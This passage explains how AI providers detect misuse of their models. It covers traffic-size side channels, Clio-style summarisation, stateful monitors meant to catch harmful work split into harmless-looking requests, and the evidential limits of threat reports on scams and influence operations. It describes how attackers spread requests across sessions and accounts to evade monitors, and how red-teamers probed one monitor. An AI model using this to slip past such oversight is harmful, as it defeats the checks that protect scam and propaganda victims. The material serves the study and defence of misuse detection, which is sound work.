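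The volume of requests per account is a less reliable clue. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Xiaomi sent about 400,000 requests over 20 days through some 1,500 accounts, or about 13 per account per day. A threshold of 500 requests a day would catch Alibaba's average account at its peak but not Xiaomi's, and it would also flag honest businesses whose software uses the API all day.

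Metadata also can't show why a cluster exists. A university lab might have dozens of accounts on one network, paid for with one card and busiest before the same deadline. Even a fraudulent cluster can serve several purposes. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and some of Alibaba's accounts also carried traffic for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could reasonably ban such accounts for their fake identities or stolen cards without knowing what each person behind them wanted.

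To recognize distillation, Anthropic also had to look at the content of the accounts' prompts. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might request this, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times.

Distillation is relatively easy to detect from patterns of use because it takes many requests and the copying happens on the provider's servers. The Kenyan marketer who asked for tweets in batches of 50 left a much smaller trace, and a scam center's accounts might look like those of a small company whose staff work at night.

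### What the size and timing of traffic reveal

Metadata can sometimes reveal the subject of a conversation. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching a chatbot's encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or a government, could work out what a user was asking about.

The method relies on streaming. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but barely changes its length:

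$$\text{size of encrypted piece} = \text{size of original piece} + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. An observer therefore sees a sequence of sizes and pauses, and different subjects tend to produce different sequences.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their single target topic. They used a model to generate 100 versions of the question and put each version to a chatbot 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, then trained classifiers using only the sizes and timings of the replies. They held back a fifth of the money-laundering questions to test the classifiers on wordings absent from their training data.

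They repeated this for 28 models. For 17 of them, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of target conversations found). They then projected how the classifiers would perform with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall.

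That projection is fragile, as the researchers partly acknowledge. For several models, projected precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm would cause that drop if the test contained about 2,300 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. If the test was that small, the true false-alarm rate could be about one in 800 even when the test found no false alarms. At that rate, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct in the 10,000-to-1 setting.

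The basic finding that traffic patterns carry information about the topic is much better supported. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed replies. In a test on one model, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and the researchers think attacks on padded replies are probably not practical with current techniques.

An AI provider rarely needs this method, because it can read requests as it processes them. The study is more relevant to the records a provider keeps afterwards. A provider that deletes a conversation but keeps a detailed log of the size and timing of each piece may still be able to infer something about the subject. A log of only the total length would reveal less, though McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which a reply's total length helped identify the language a model was translating into.

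Knowing the topic would not show what the user intended. The target questions included "Is it illegal to engage in money laundering?" A law student might ask this, as might a new bank employee or someone whose online "employer" has asked them to forward payments from their own account. A professional money launderer presumably knows the answer, so even a perfect detector for this topic would flag mostly people who had done nothing wrong, some of whom might be fraud victims.

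### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

An invented example shows how rarity affects a detector. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and scammers run 100 of them. A detector catches 99% of the scammers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 99 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms, so the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%.$$

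The detector is very good by most standards, but there are 9,999 honest accounts for each scam account.

Adding a second signal can help a lot. Suppose it is 50 times as common among scam accounts as among honest ones, and independent of the first signal. It multiplies the odds that a flagged account is a scam by 50:

$$\frac{99}{9{,}999} \times 50 \approx 0.5,$$

or one scam account for every two honest ones. About 33% of the accounts with both signals are then scams. A third signal of the same strength would raise this to about 96%.

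A provider that requires more signals also misses more scammers. If the second signal appears in half of scam accounts and 1% of honest ones, the provider would flag about 50 scam accounts and 100 honest ones. Investigators could review those 150 accounts far more easily than 10,098, but they would miss half of the scammers.

The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that an honest account wrongly flagged by the first detector is no more likely than any other honest account to show the second signal. Real signals are seldom independent, because a single innocent circumstance often produces several of them. Someone living where the provider doesn't offer its service may use a VPN, a foreign phone number and a borrowed payment card to get access. Two classifiers applied to the same text may also make the same mistake.

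Suppose that 20% of the wrongly flagged accounts show the second signal, instead of 1%. About 50 scam accounts and 2,000 honest ones would then show both signals, so only about 2% of the provider's flags would be right. To find out whether a second signal helps, a provider has to measure it among accounts that the first detector has flagged, not among users in general.

It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is measured per conversation or per account. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of conversations, an honest user who has 50 conversations a month has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm that month, assuming the errors are independent ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). A rate that seems tolerable per conversation could therefore be far too high for deciding which accounts to ban.

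How many false alarms a provider can accept depends on what it does with flagged accounts. If 1% of flags are right, banning every flagged account would be indefensible, but running a second automated check that takes little compute on each one could make sense.

### Clio: summaries instead of transcripts

Staff can't read millions of conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations without showing staff the text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe roughly these steps:

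1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a short description, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.
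5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check so that a small ring of accounts stays visible. A few authorized staff can trace a group back to its accounts and, in effect, use the summaries to choose which transcripts to read.

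One group contained many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and found a coordinated spam operation. Clio also revealed accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Clio groups requests by meaning, so it caught some activity that a search for matching text would have missed.

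Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about American politics. Most of the activity Anthropic then removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited at the time.

Clio can also reveal weaknesses in classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning conversations were, then compared its average rating for each group of conversations with how often the safety classifiers had flagged that group. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. In some groups where they differed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The missed translations matter here because scammers use models heavily for translation, although the researchers weren't testing scam messages.

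Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it will probably miss a careful fraudster working alone. It can't establish what users intend or what they do outside the chat. Tamkin and colleagues exclude some customers with zero data retention from safety runs. Anthropic takes no automatic action based only on how Clio groups conversations.

In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic use summaries to monitor a model that operates a computer. Their system summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries, so a reviewer can start with an overview and work down to specific interactions. They describe it as early research.

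Outside researchers have also used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only categories and percentages. Some categories described violations of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic passes aggregate data of this kind to its safeguards team. It let the researchers see most of these categories, but withheld or changed ones that described how users got around its protections.

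The pilot also showed that summaries can put conversations into misleading categories when a question is badly worded, and nobody can catch the mistake by reading the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions worked well there but failed on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Summaries designed to detect fraud could easily go wrong in the same way, for instance if a question didn't distinguish translating a love letter from writing one.

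Summaries can also leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that extracted the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic target chats. In an earlier audit that Anthropic commissioned from Imperial College London, testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider a strong enough attacker and that the system needs formal privacy guarantees. Their attack assumes that outsiders can see the summaries, so it is mainly a concern for published data and less of a concern for safety results that only a few employees can open.

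### Monitors that combine evidence

People can split harmful work into many requests that each look harmless. Three papers test stateful monitors against this tactic, each using a different method to connect the requests.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, note that Clio's creators published no figures on how well it detects abuse. They built a benchmark from 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer, along with some cybersecurity questions. They generated small, harmless-looking requests from the refused questions, and similar requests from questions that models answer freely. A detector had to tell the two kinds of request apart.

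The researchers measured detector performance with AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 when it judged each request alone, and 0.76 after training on a fifth of the data.

The monitor keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history. Histories in the test ranged from 10 to 400 prompts. A model then reads the saved prompts together and decides whether to flag the user. This method raised the trained Llama Guard's score from 0.76 to 0.79, and that of Llama 3 70B, a larger model, from 0.71 to 0.86.

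That is real progress, but an AUC of 0.86 means that, on average, a harmful user still looks less suspicious than 14% of harmless users. In the invented example of a million accounts, that is about 140,000 honest accounts. The researchers also found that false alarms rose when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history, as they might for a scammer who also uses the model for ordinary office work.

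**A list of components.** Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, track what a model has produced for a user and disregard what the user says it is for. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a model reads the replies and marks which components they contain. With $v_j$ as the list of yes/no marks for session $j$, the user's record is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

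which means that a component counts if it appeared in any session. The monitor flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

The researchers tested this on 336 scenarios, using ordinary conversations from WildChat and attack attempts they had generated. They compared it with a detector that judged each session separately and one that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history.

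| Detector | Attacks caught | Share of flags that were right | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | about 2% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | about 4% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | about 4% |

The last column assumes that half of the scenarios were attacks, which fits the researchers' description of a balanced test and the percentages they report. On that assumption, Magnet caught 126 of 168 attacks with six false alarms, and the detector that kept 20 messages caught 121 with seven false alarms. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, since the list of components helped catch only five more attacks.

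The share of correct flags was high partly because half of the test cases were attacks. With 100 scammers among a million accounts, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce 75 correct flags and about 36,000 false alarms, so about 0.2% of flags would be correct.

Magnet's records never shrink, which could make this problem worse over time. Suppose an attack has three components, and an honest web developer has a 5% chance of producing each one in any given month. If the chances are independent, the developer has almost no chance of producing all three in the first month, but a 35% chance of producing them all within two years. A provider could reduce this problem by letting old marks expire, but that would also help a patient attacker.

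**Clusters across accounts.** Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, connect requests by their meaning, whichever account sent them. Their monitor works like this:

1. A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation, scores each request for suspiciousness.
2. The system computes an embedding of the request and its context, then assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests or starts a new one.
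3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious examples.
4. If the new request scores highly, or the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious examples, a second model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one.

Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The second model runs rarely, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

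The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in public collections of coding and web-chat conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it. They used the standard monitor alone as the baseline.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
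| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a looser setting, the stateful monitor caught 85% of attacks at the 100-to-1 ratio while wrongly blocking 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for the standard monitor at the same catch rate. Early detection also matters, because an attack stopped at its last step may already have done its damage. On the researchers' measure of the slowest detections, the stateful monitor needed about 25 harmful steps and the standard one about 37. However, the standard monitor was running at a different setting that caught fewer attacks.

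These gains are useful but uncertain, because each test used only 50 attack tasks. A difference of 11 percentage points is five or six attacks. The advantage also narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. At 100 to 1, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means about 1.5 wrongly blocked conversations for every harmful one, and at 10,000 to 1 it would mean about 147.

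Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. The researchers found and reduced weaknesses, including suspicious examples that stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. They also found that the monitor could catch ordinary attempts to get past a model's refusals, because people reused variations of the same approach even after switching IDs. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues still conclude that a determined attacker can hide much of the evidence.

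### Using these monitors on fraud and propaganda

The three monitors need different things from the provider, and none was built for the kinds of cases that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly disclose.

| Monitor | Content it reads | Content it keeps | Needs a stable account? | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer for each user | Prompts | Up to 30 prompts per user | Yes | Biology and cybersecurity questions |
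| Magnet | The model's replies | Yes/no marks | Yes | Phishing and an incendiary weapon |
| Clusters across accounts | Requests with their full context | The most suspicious requests in each cluster | No | Cybersecurity exercises |

Of the tasks tested, phishing is the closest to fraud, since it involves impersonating an organization to steal passwords. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues mention fraudulent job applications as a motivation, but their experiments don't include any. None of the papers tests an influence operation or a long conversation with a victim.

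Clustering requests across accounts would probably work best against mass-produced propaganda, such as the Bangladeshi operator's fixed batches. But the monitor escalates a cluster only if some of its requests look suspicious, and a request for 15 headlines may not. If the provider lowers the threshold, it will also flag newsrooms and marketing agencies that work from templates. Fake dating personas create the same difficulty, since their messages would fall into the same clusters as those from honest companion apps.

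A component list might work well for scams like the fake law firms in "False Witness". Experts could list an invented firm, a forged bar membership card, a demand for fees in advance, and an agreement that discourages the client from consulting anyone else. A real lawyer might ask for help with one or two of these, but would be unlikely to ask for a forged card. The list would be less useful for a romance scam run mostly from ready-made scripts, because the model would never produce some of the components. Someone also has to describe a scam before the monitor can look for it.

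The larger problem is deciding whose requests belong together. Magnet and the per-user buffer assume one account per person, which doesn't hold for traffic from resellers and may not hold for a scam center with one account per department. Isak and Dressman suggest linking activity by payment method, device or network address instead. A monitor could then use this metadata to decide which accounts to consider together, and use content to see what they had been doing.

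Linking accounts by payment card could cause false alarms, though. If a reseller pays for 500 customers' accounts with a few cards, those customers may soon collectively produce every component of some attack without any of them intending it. The provider would have good reason to act against the reseller, but not to conclude that anybody was running a scam.

Magnet could fit best with limits on data retention, because it can delete the text after each session and keep only the marks. As with other systems that delete conversations, deleting the text would make it harder to settle appeals or find misuse that the monitor missed at the time.

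To learn how these methods perform on real fraud, a provider would have to test them on its own traffic, where it doesn't know how many scammers there are. It can investigate a sample of flags to see how many are right, but this won't show how many scammers the monitor missed. To help find missed scammers, the provider could use scams reported by WhatsApp or researchers and check whether its monitor had already flagged the accounts involved. If it had flagged only 10 of 50, that would be a useful warning that the monitor misses many scammers, even though outsiders are likely to report the scams that are easiest for them to see.

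## How much provider threat reports can prove

In the monitoring experiments, researchers planted the attacks, so they knew how many a monitor had missed. Nobody knows how many real scams and influence operations monitors miss, and much of what the public knows about these operations comes from the providers' threat reports.

Some claims in these reports are much more reliable than others. OpenAI has a record of what a user asked ChatGPT to write, so it is unlikely to be wrong about that. It needs evidence from elsewhere to establish who employed the user or whether the posts changed anyone's mind. Outsiders can sometimes check that evidence, but they can't see the prompts. In the "Fish Food" case, for example, a reader could look up the six tweets on X but would have to take OpenAI's word that they came from one batch.

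### What each company counts

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, and Anthropic published its first in March 2025. Google, Microsoft and Meta had been reporting on hackers or fake accounts for years before they added AI misuse to their reports, and what they count still reflects that earlier focus.

| Company | What it mainly counts | How it names the people involved | What an outsider can check |
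|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Networks of banned accounts | Nicknames, such as "No Bell" | Screenshots of posts, hashtags, some websites |
| Anthropic | Selected cases | Numbers with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group" | Websites, fake accounts, network addresses, app names |
| Google | Use of Gemini by groups its security staff already track | Often numbers, such as APT42 | Mostly descriptions, with technical details of some malware |
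| Microsoft | Activity of the hacking groups it tracks | Weather names, such as Midnight Blizzard | Technical details of malware and servers |
| Meta | Accounts, Pages and groups it removed | Usually the country or company behind the network | Public lists of websites and some accounts |

Adding these counts together would make little sense. "No Bell" was a single ChatGPT account, while the fake-news operation in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts. A combined total could also count the same people twice if they appear under different names. OpenAI noticed that an influence operation in Anthropic's first report had links to an actor OpenAI had exposed in 2024 as "A2Z".

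Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reports that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the use of Gemini by influence operators. This figure covers only operators Google had identified, so it partly depends on which groups its staff knew best.

The companies also express doubt about attribution differently. OpenAI usually writes that accounts "likely originated" somewhere, while Anthropic often gives a confidence level. For example, Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, but low confidence that a contractor, rather than a Chinese state agency, ran an operation to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters.

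Readers can't recalculate these confidence levels. In the Emirati case, part of the evidence was a file of standing instructions that named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic describes the file but doesn't publish it. Readers can look up the websites that Anthropic lists and see who registered them or which servers they share, but this won't show that Claude wrote the articles.

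### How the cases came to light

OpenAI started investigating "No Bell" after a lead from Meta. The user, who was probably in Russia, wrote about African politics in English but sometimes pasted in Russian edits from a manager. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said would antagonize Donald Trump's team.

Some of the user's posts appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets. Facebook's public settings listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine for a few of these Pages. The settings also showed that a Page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally named "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably bought it from someone else. Meta could notice all of this without knowing who had written the posts.

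Anthropic's case in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project of the research group INPACT. The project has reported that Wagner created and funded a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. Anthropic reported that a Russian-speaking operator had Claude draft contracts requiring the station's staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting but gave it a neutral label. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved, so the attribution doesn't depend only on Anthropic's account.

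The tip about Kenya came from OpenAI. The operator there had Claude write tweets praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and used the same template to advertise retail brands.

Anthropic's own systems found the operation targeting Malaysia, in which an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections. The platform combined voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site. The company did so much of the engineering with Claude that Anthropic had far more to detect than a few political posts.

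The table below covers 23 cases from 2025 and 2026. It includes the influence operations in OpenAI's reports of October 2025, February 2026 and June 2026 and in Anthropic's report of September 2026, along with six cases of fraud or fake recruitment.

| Cases | Total | Outside tip | Company's own detection or investigation | No route given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, influence | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
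| Anthropic, influence | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI, scams and fake recruiters | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic, scams | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **23** | **5** | **7** | **11** |

The two fraud cases with outside tips are the Cambodian network that WhatsApp reported to OpenAI and the Telegram bot that an independent researcher had found.

Nearly half of the case descriptions omit how the misuse was detected, so the share of cases that depended on outsiders could be anywhere from 22% to 70%. Even among the seven internal cases, Anthropic attributes five to investigations without explaining what prompted them, which could have been a classifier, a suspicious payment or a newspaper article.

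The companies may have good reasons to be vague, since an operator who learns which mistake led to a ban can avoid repeating it. But the missing information makes it hard to judge how well their monitoring works. OpenAI's influence cases, for example, don't show whether the company finds most operations itself or mainly reacts to tips.

### Why totals can't measure how common misuse is

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month. That figure depends on three things:

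$$\text{reported networks} = \text{networks operating} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share published}.$$

OpenAI would report 40 networks if it detected half of 80 and published every case, or if it detected 2% of 4,000 and published half of those cases. An increase in that number from one year to the next could come from more misuse, better detection or a decision to write longer reports.

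Neither company publishes a miss rate, and neither could easily calculate one. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its reports would probably leave out an ordinary scammer who uses a model to fix the spelling in an email, however many such scammers there are.

OpenAI's own estimates suggest that the case count leaves out a lot. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. If "millions" means at least two million, scammers would be using it at least about 700,000 times a month. This figure is very rough, because OpenAI doesn't define a "time" or explain how it made either estimate. But we probably can't learn much about activity on that scale from a few dozen published networks.

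The cases are also skewed toward certain countries. None of the 23 was attributed to operators in the United States. This may partly reflect who runs influence operations, but detection probably plays a role. Users in countries the provider blocks, such as China and Iran, have to disguise their location, which is both a warning sign and grounds for a ban. An American marketing firm that wrote fake grassroots posts would not need to do this and could use its real address and company credit card.

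In principle, two independent lists of cases would allow a better estimate. Ecologists use this method to count animals, by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If a provider finds $n_1$ operations, outside researchers find $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the provider finds 40 operations, the researchers find 30, and 10 are on both lists. The provider found a third of the researchers' cases, so its 40 are perhaps a third of the total, which would be 120.

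This only works if the two lists are independent. If five of the shared cases were on the provider's list only because the researchers had sent a tip, then the provider found 35 cases by itself, five of which the researchers also found, and the estimate rises to 210. Applying the method to real threat reports would require knowing how the provider found each case, which many reports leave out. The method would also miss scams that are almost invisible to both sides, such as one that takes place entirely in private chats and uses a self-hosted model.

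### What low reach means in public and in private

Most of the influence operations got low ratings on the Breakout Scale. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases: one in Category 1, three in Category 2, three in Category 3 and one in Category 4. Two of OpenAI's February 2026 cases, "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" (a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina), reached the low end of Category 4. Both were rated that high because news websites published some of their articles, though their Facebook Pages attracted very few people.

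Low engagement is reasonably good evidence that a public post failed. A tweet with no replies and four views can't have persuaded many people. But some conclusions in provider reports go further than the evidence. Anthropic writes that the Kenyan campaign was confined to fake accounts and local influencers, "failing to reach or influence any real people." Investigators can't establish that nobody was influenced, and local influencers presumably have some real followers.

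High numbers can also be misleading. The Malaysian platform let its users choose how many artificial views a target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the prime minister's account. An outsider who counted views would have included the artificial ones that the company sold.

A radio broadcast leaves no view count. Anthropic put the Central African operation in Category Four because an FM station broadcast its material every day and local news outlets carried it. This shows the operation had access to a real audience, but not how many people listened or believed what they heard.

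In private channels, a lack of visible reach means much less. Suppose an effective public campaign leaves signs that investigators can find nine times out of ten, but an effective private campaign does so only one time in ten. Suppose also that ineffective campaigns never leave such signs, and that an investigator starts out thinking a campaign is equally likely to be effective or not. If the investigator finds nothing, the chance that it was effective falls to

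$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 9\%$$

for the public campaign, but only to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 1} \approx 47\%$$

for the private one. The numbers are invented, but they show why an investigator who finds no trace of a Telegram conversation has learned very little about its effect.

Outsiders can check some private activity later. The Emirati operator had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview of trends mentions "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but the case study says that Anthropic can't confirm whether the testimony reached its audience. The UN broadcasts these sessions online, so anyone with the speakers' names could probably check within a few hours, but Anthropic doesn't publish the names.

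It is also hard to tell whether bans kept these audiences small. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. That is plausible, but most influence operations that nobody stops may also fail to build one. An operation that continued after a ban could help test this. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind a Chinese operation it called "Nine—emdash Line", but part of the operation's network on X kept posting. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found this part of the network. If the network's posts did equally badly before and after the ban, the ban probably didn't limit their reach, but OpenAI doesn't report that comparison.

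### Starting from the published propaganda

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with what an operation published. Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues took this approach in *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), studying the Russian-linked propaganda site DCWeekly before and after it began using generative AI.

Researchers found that the site published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted AI. In their survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones, so the site had increased its output without an obvious loss of quality.

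An AI provider would struggle to do this study with its own records, because it never sees what an operation published before adopting the provider's model. Anthropic can't tell from its records whether the Kenyan marketer would have posted just as many tweets without Claude.

This approach can't easily show that AI caused the whole difference, because a news site may change its staff, budget or subjects at about the same time as it adopts AI. The survey measured how persuasive people found articles that researchers had given them, so it couldn't show how many people would have come across the site on their own. The approach also needs a public archive, so nobody could use it on a romance scam.

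Outside sources have also corrected or confirmed individual provider reports. OpenAI lowered its rating of the "Stop News" case from 3 to 2 because outside research showed that the partnerships in it were fictional. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public alerts about "False Witness". Anthropic caught a surveillance product at the pilot stage that closely resembled one the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files.

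These checks are encouraging, but they cover cases that had left some public evidence, so they don't measure how accurate the providers are about the rest.

### The June 2026 cases about American technology

In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed two campaigns that probably originated in China and tried to influence American debates about technology. They are a good test of how much a threat report can prove, because OpenAI had an unusually direct interest in those debates.

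In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, ChatGPT users posed as Americans and blamed AI data centers for rising electricity bills. For instance, they asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's auctions, based on reporting from a real regional newspaper. Accounts on X posted the results alongside links to genuine news stories.

The users behind "Tech and Tariffs" generated cartoons and comments that criticized US trade and technology policy. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked this campaign to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data.

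OpenAI was fairly careful in saying who was responsible. It thinks the data center users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The "Tech and Tariffs" users wrote like people connected to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. Neither finding shows that China's national government ordered a campaign against American data centers.

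Some press coverage was less cautious. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that China was likely behind the operation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article, however, noted that the company had not directly attributed the campaigns to the Chinese government.

The campaigns seem to have had very little effect. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One and found no meaningful breakout for the data center posts. CyberScoop reports ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns, but OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), a separate page about the data center campaign, gives no rating. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the operation had changed it.

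Researchers outside the company mostly agree. In Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), Darren Linvill, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, said of a coordinated Chinese effort, "We haven't found much." He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China had no need to make them because real people already opposed the data centers.

Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites surveys by the news site Heatmap in which registered voters were evenly split on a nearby data center in August 2025. By May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% in favor. The Chinese accounts' posts can't plausibly explain a shift that large because almost nobody engaged with them, even though the accounts were active during the winter between the surveys. Masley concludes that the evidence for a meaningful Chinese role is weak.

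In comments to Al Jazeera quoted in The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*, Linvill also questioned whether China would use OpenAI's chatbots if it were serious about using chatbots to influence the debate. His question is relevant to every provider's reports. OpenAI can most easily catch operators who are willing to send their plans to an American company, and they may be less capable or less careful than the ones it can't see. The weak results in its reports could therefore make AI-assisted propaganda look less effective than it is.

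### Commercial and political interests

OpenAI wants to build data centers, so it benefits if people think foreign governments are stirring up opposition to them. CyberScoop pointed out that the company "is not a neutral party", and The Next Web (2026) called the timing convenient. OpenAI's language also sounds more like a policy paper than an investigation. It describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of US technological leadership and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics".

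The findings themselves are less self-serving. OpenAI said that the debate was genuine and that the campaign had apparently failed, when it could have left the impact vague. A company's statement is more credible when it works against the company's interest. OpenAI also didn't start the theory that foreign actors were behind opposition to data centers. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for that opposition in May, before the report came out.

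Still, people can use a report to support claims it doesn't make. Nickel and colleagues expected this one to fuel Republican and pro-AI claims of foreign meddling. Some claims already circulating were far more extreme. Kevin O'Leary, who is developing a huge data center in Utah, accused a local nonprofit of working for the Chinese government and, according to one of its staff, claimed it was receiving millions of dollars. Tax records showed that the nonprofit's annual revenue was about $200,000, roughly what it had been for a decade.

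Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a broader criticism in the National Education Policy Center's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*. She objects to a 2025 NPR story whose only sources were OpenAI's reports and an OpenAI employee. In her view, such coverage lets OpenAI pose as a defender against China while it lobbies against regulation, and distracts from the company's responsibility for making the tools. She also argues that the coverage normalizes surveillance by a private company, since OpenAI can examine conversations without a warrant.

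Her complaint about sourcing seems right, and it still applies to some coverage. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, from CyberScoop, quotes no outside expert on Anthropic's September 2026 findings. NPR did better with the data center story, interviewing Linvill and people O'Leary had accused.

The argument about responsibility is harder to apply to the reports themselves. A company that published nothing would avoid the publicity Bender objects to, but the public would know less about how people misuse its products. Her concern about surveillance is stronger, because every detailed case study shows how much the provider can read. To publish more evidence for its claims, OpenAI would have to expose more of its users' conversations.

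Providers withhold details from their threat reports for several reasons. OpenAI redacts victims' information from the scammers' documents it publishes. Anthropic withheld names in its biological cases because identifying the scientists could put them in danger. It also told Apple and Google how fake dating apps had evaded app review but didn't publish the full details, presumably so that other developers couldn't copy the method.

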